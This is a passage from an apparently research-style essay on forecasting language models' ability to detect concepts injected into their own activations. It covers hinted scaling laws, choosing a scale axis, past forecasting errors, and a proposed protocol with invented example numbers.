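The main comparisons also leave out tests on which every model in a family scored zero. On these tests, a hinted law could wrongly predict that scores will rise. That would be a serious error for self-monitoring, since it is unclear whether some forms of it will appear at all without special training.

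Hints can also help rank weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. One hinted attempt per problem recovered that order about as well as five ordinary attempts. Ranking the models by their loss on the worked solutions, which is a graded score, did worse than ordinary attempts. On a set of hard exam questions, the loss ranking was unrelated to the true order. A graded score can therefore vary smoothly and still poorly predict the yes-or-no score the forecaster cares about.

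### Hints for self-monitoring

The transfer to self-monitoring proposed below is new and untested. The main difficulty is that van Adrichem and colleagues' hints reveal part of the answer, which a model in a self-monitoring test is supposed to get from its own activations. For example, if the prompt says that the injected concept is something found at the seaside, a model could guess "ocean" without any access to its activations.

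Hints that reveal the answer also lead to bad forecasts. Suppose a hint reveals the full answer on half the trials. A model with a true success rate of 1% then scores 50.5%, and one with a true rate of 5% scores 52.5%. The hint raises both scores far above zero but shrinks the gap between them from four points to two. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a hint of this kind as a comparison, and their own methods did better.

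A suitable hint should make the state easier to report without revealing it. One candidate is a shorter list of answers. An experimenter could ask which of ten sentences contained an injection, then which of five, then which of two. Chance accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, so the fitted curve needs a different lower limit for each list. Signal detection theory predicts that a model with a d′ of 1 for each sentence should be right about 34% of the time with ten sentences and 76% with two. If a real model's accuracy rises by much more or less than predicted, the shorter list has changed the task in some other way.

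Another option is to include worked examples in the prompt. These would be earlier trials, some with real injections, each followed by the correct answer, and the number of examples would be the hint level. However, larger models are generally better at learning from examples, so the same four examples might help a 70B model more than a 1B model, which would violate the formula's assumption that they help both equally.

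An explanatory prompt could also work, and the experimenter could vary its length by truncating it. Kulveit and colleagues' document on AI introspection helped two Qwen models but not a Llama model, so a forecaster would have to measure the prompt's effect in each model family.

Injection strength is a poor choice of hint, although it is already a number the experimenter can turn up. A stronger injection can push the model towards "yes" on any question, and beyond some point it garbles the reply. Accuracy may therefore rise for the wrong reason and then fall, but the formula requires a steady rise. A stronger injection also changes the state the model has to report, while a hint should change only how much help the model gets in reporting it.

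Every hint needs two checks. Sham trials, which use the same hint but no injection, would show whether the hint makes the model more likely to claim an injection. Giving the hint to an unmodified copy of the model and asking it about the injected model would show how well the answer can be guessed from the hint alone. If the copy does as well as the injected model, the hinted score is not evidence of self-monitoring.

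### An invented forecast

Suppose that a model's success rate at reporting an injection follows

success rate = σ(1.5C − 18 + h),

where C is the logarithm of the number of parameters and h is the value of the hint. This is van Adrichem and colleagues' formula with limits of 0 and 1 and no floor. A prompt that explains the experiment has a value of 3.

| Parameters | No hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
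| 1 billion | 1% | 18% |
| 10 billion | 5% | 50% |
| 100 billion | 18% | 82% |

The hint raises the score as much as a hundredfold increase in size does, since 3/1.5 = 2 tenfold increases. The 1B model with the hint therefore scores the same as the 100B model without it.

Suppose a forecaster can test only the 1B and 10B models and wants to predict the 100B model's score without the hint. With 500 trials on each, all without the hint, the 95% interval for the forecast runs from about 6% to 42%. If half of each model's 500 trials include the hint, the interval narrows to roughly 10% to 31%. Hinted trials give a better estimate of the slope because a score of 18% or 50% constrains the curve more than a score of 1%.

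The interval is still wide, partly because the forecaster has to estimate how much the hint raises scores by comparing hinted scores with ordinary scores near zero. Using several levels of the hint would work better than only turning it on or off. If half of the explanation has a value of 1.5 and all of it has a value of 3, the forecaster can extend that line back to no explanation.

The calculation gives too high a forecast if larger models make better use of the hint. Suppose the hint has a value of 3 for the 1B model but 4 for the 10B model. The hinted scores are then 18% and 73%, which imply a slope of 2.5 per tenfold increase instead of 1.5. A forecaster who applied that slope to the 10B model's ordinary score would predict 38% for the 100B model, about twice the true figure. Forecasters need more than two models to test whether the hint has the same value at every size.

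### Parameters, computation, loss or date

The formula doesn't specify how to measure "scale". Parameter count is the easiest measure to find for open models, but it ignores how much text the model was trained on. Pretraining computation includes both. It is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An 8B model takes about 5 × 10²² FLOPs to train on one trillion tokens and 7 × 10²³ on fifteen trillion, but both versions would have the same horizontal position on a plot against parameters.

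Pretraining loss also reflects better data and better methods. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored about the same when their loss was the same, which makes loss attractive as the horizontal axis. Frontier developers kept their losses private until November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the company's measurements and proposed loss as a shared measure for comparing developers' models. Anthropic followed in December.

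METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's loss data for 13 models, measured on code that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on the method, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times.

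A change of pace like this could make self-monitoring appear to jump. Suppose that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 0.1 whenever loss falls by 0.01, and that a model succeeds 5% of the time. Its successors would reach about 9% after three years at the old pace, but 20% after one year at the new pace. A plot of success rate against date would show a sudden acceleration, while a plot of log-odds against loss would show a straight line.

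The faster pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed progress then arrived all at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

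Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

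In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve in ways that their base model's loss doesn't capture. He used 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and predicted each one's score on a broad capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the best open models' improvement of 13.3 points a year.

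The missing part is probably larger for self-monitoring. Preference optimization changed OLMo's detection of injections without changing the network's position on an axis of pretraining loss. A reasonable compromise is to use loss as the axis and estimate a separate shift for each post-training recipe. Forecasters also have to measure loss on the same text for every model and correct for tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), because splitting text differently changes the score.

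Date is the weakest of the four axes because it stands in for whatever developers changed that year, but it can be useful when they publish nothing else. Even then, a trend across many companies can hide what happened at each one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up to the months when developers introduced reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI sped up in 2024 but Anthropic only in late 2025. All nine models in Lindsey's comparison predate Anthropic's speed-up, so a line fitted to their capabilities by date would have been too flat for the Claude models that followed.

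Anthropic could plot detection in its own models against all four axes. If detection rose steadily as loss fell, but not when plotted by date, the gap between the older Claude models and Opus 4.1 would look more like the result of faster progress in pretraining than of a threshold in self-monitoring.

### Why recent forecasts were too low

Forecasters have often underestimated recent progress across many AI abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

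Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but still too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that.

He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. He also read low scores on the wrong scale. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10% to reach only 12% in the same time.

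The S-curve in van Adrichem and colleagues' formula accounts for this almost automatically. In log-odds, the step from 2% to 4% is 0.71 and the step from 10% to 20% is 0.81, while the step from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a detection rate rise from 1% to 5% should therefore take it seriously, if there were enough trials to distinguish the two rates. In the invented example, the rate reaches 18% just after that rise.

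Forecasts of progress in mathematics were too low, but that is not a good reason to raise every forecast of self-monitoring. Developers work hard to improve mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning suits both because a computer can check the answers. Detecting injected concepts has not been a comparable goal. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which it built from a coding test with limited attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task. For the same reason, self-monitoring might not accelerate, at least until a developer trains for it.

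A correct forecast of a test score can also mislead about practical use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from capability scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap could be as large for self-monitoring. A model that can identify which of ten sentences contains a strong concept vector may still fail to report a subtle change during a long task.

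### A protocol for forecasting self-monitoring

A forecast should begin with a precise target that includes a threshold for success. For example, it could predict that a model will report at least 80% of injections of new concepts, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Confirming that false-alarm rate takes about 300 sham trials without a false alarm. A forecast such as "introspection will improve" is too vague to be proved wrong.

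Forecasters also have to specify in the target what help the model gets. In the invented example, the model reaches 80% at 84 billion parameters with the hint, but only at about 8 trillion without it. If a developer could include the hint in every prompt, 84 billion is the figure to plan around.

Next, the forecaster needs at least five models of different sizes from one family, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale and post-trained in the same way. One is for testing the forecast. The other four are enough to fit a line and see whether the trend curves, which can't be seen reliably with only two or three. Retraining the smaller models with different random seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

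Few existing families meet these conditions. OLMo 2 has only four sizes. Qwen2.5 has enough sizes, but the 32B assistant refused to answer far more often than the smaller ones, which suggests that post-training affected the sizes differently. Delphi may be the best starting point, because its models share one pretraining recipe and most budgets have three seeds. Researchers could give every Delphi model the same preference optimization. But even the largest Delphi model, which solved about a quarter of the GSM8K problems, may be too weak to show much self-monitoring.

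The forecaster should then give each model a graded score and a yes-or-no score on the same trials, including the sham trials and control questions that a graded measure requires. The layer and injection strength should be chosen on one set of concepts and the results reported on another. It is usually better to fit the graded score first, because it is less likely to be stuck near zero. Converting that forecast into a yes-or-no rate requires the model's false-alarm rate as well as d′. If the forecast d′ is 2, the model will report about 37% of injections when its false-alarm rate is 1%, and about 14% when that rate is 0.1%.

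The forecaster should write down the prediction for the largest model before testing it. Two simple baselines are useful for comparison: that the largest model will score the same as the next largest, and that its log-odds will continue in a straight line. If a hinted law can't predict better than these, it isn't worth the extra trials. A result far above the predicted range would be evidence of an unforeseen rise. Researchers should repeat the result with another seed before looking for a new mechanism, since forecasts from single seeds were about three times as inaccurate in Delphi.

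Finally, the forecast needs a range that allows for a change in training, because a curve fitted under one recipe applies only to that recipe and the developer of the next model may use another. Earlier experiments on single networks suggest roughly how large the effect of such a change could be. The next table converts those results into log-odds and applies the same shift to the 100B model in the invented example.

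| Change in training | Observed effect | Shift in log-odds | The 18% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 18% |
| Preference optimization in OLMo | Correct naming from 1.7% to 7.0% | 1.5 | 49% |
| Weaker tendency to refuse in Gemma3-27B | Hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8% | 2.7 | 76% |
| Training on the task in Llama 3 70B | Hit rate from 1.7% to 86.9% | 5.9 | 99% |

The shifts are only rough guides. They come from different models and measures, and much of the increase in Gemma may reflect a greater tendency to answer "yes". Even so, the smallest shift is as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in size in the example.

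A separate forecast for each kind of training, with the probability that the developer will use it, is more useful to a developer than one wide range from 10% to 99%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to no relevant change, 20% to a change as large as preference optimization in OLMo, and 10% to a larger one. The chance that the 100B model reports more than half of injections is then about 20%, and almost all of that comes from the possible changes in training.
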